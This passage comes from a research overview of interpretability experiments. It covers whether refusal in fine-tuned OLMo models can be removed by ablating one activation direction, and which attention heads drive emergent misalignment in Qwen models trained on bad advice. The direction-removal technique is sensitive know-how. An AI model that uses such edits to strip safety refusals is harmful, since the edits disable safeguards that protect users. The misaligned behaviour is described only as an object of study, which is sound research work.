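where σ₁² is the activations' total squared extent along their most prominent direction, σ₂² the extent along the next, and so on. If all the activations lie along one direction, the stable rank is 1. Squared extents of 9 and 1 give 10/9, or about 1.1, while 5 and 5 give 2. Labunets applied it to the differences between each refused prompt's activation and the average harmless one.

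Labunets trained copies of OLMo-2-1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words. To make the comparison fair, Labunets tested each copy when it first refused at least 60% of the prompts. Copies trained with more opening words generally had a higher stable rank, and removing the difference in means stopped fewer of their refusals.

For two of the copies, Labunets also tracked the effect of removal during training. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 0.55 with 8 openings and 0.375 with 16. On 40 prompts, those are drops of 22 and 15 refusals, and the gap between them could be chance. The trend across all five copies is more persuasive. Labunets also computed each direction from the same prompts used to test it, which biases the test toward a large effect, so a weak effect is informative.

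The experiment shows that training data can change how well removing one direction works. It doesn't show which kind of distribution the varied openings produced, because Labunets didn't remove several directions together. A higher stable rank also doesn't mean that more directions cause refusal, because some of the added variation may only determine whether a refusal begins with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". A useful next step would be to measure a removal curve for each copy, scored on complete responses. If the copy trained with 16 openings needed more directions removed than the copy trained with one, even after a search for the best single direction, the case for distribution would be much stronger.

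The removal effect was largest around the time the refusal rate first reached its maximum, and it shrank with further training. Refusal can also return when training continues after an edit, so any estimate of refusal's dimension applies only to the checkpoint tested.

### Shared location and shared function

Researchers can also test whether a disposition is distributed across a model's components. Models trained on different data can rely on the same attention heads for a disposition without sharing a mechanism, since the heads may function differently in each model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested for this difference in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*.

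Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. In each model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the activations along that model's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three models. If the rankings were random, the expected number would be about 0.001, so the overlap is not a coincidence. But some overlap is expected because all three models started as copies of the same network.

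Haseeb and Tahir then tested whether the heads matter. They replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model, and compared the effect with that of replacing ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
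| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top heads clearly contribute to misalignment, and replacing them didn't make the text less coherent. But other components also contribute, especially in the medical model.

To compare what the three shared heads do, the researchers copied their outputs from one fine-tuned model, the donor, into another, the target. They measured the target's preference P for a misaligned answer over an aligned one and calculated

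recovery = (P with donor's outputs − P with original model's outputs) / (P with target's own outputs − P with original model's outputs)

A recovery of 1 means the donor's heads have the same effect as the target's own, and 0 means they have no more effect than the original model's heads.

| Donor | Into medical | Into financial | Into sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Financial | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
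| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The heads are at least partly interchangeable, which is stronger evidence of a shared function than their location alone. But the averages cover only nine prompts, and recovery varied widely. For medical outputs in the sports model, it ranged from 0.02 to 1.53. The heads' outputs also depend on all the earlier layers, so the heads may only be passing on a signal that each model computes differently. Haseeb and Tahir therefore don't claim that the models perform identical computations.

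Different locations can also serve the same function. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to choose the 1% of neurons most relevant to refusal. Only 3% to 6% of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both, yet an edit based on either set could make a model refuse. The paper concludes that refusal is redundant. This shows only that many sets of neurons are sufficient to install refusal, and a model that already refuses may rely on just one of them. To find out, an experimenter would have to disable each set in that model, separately and together.
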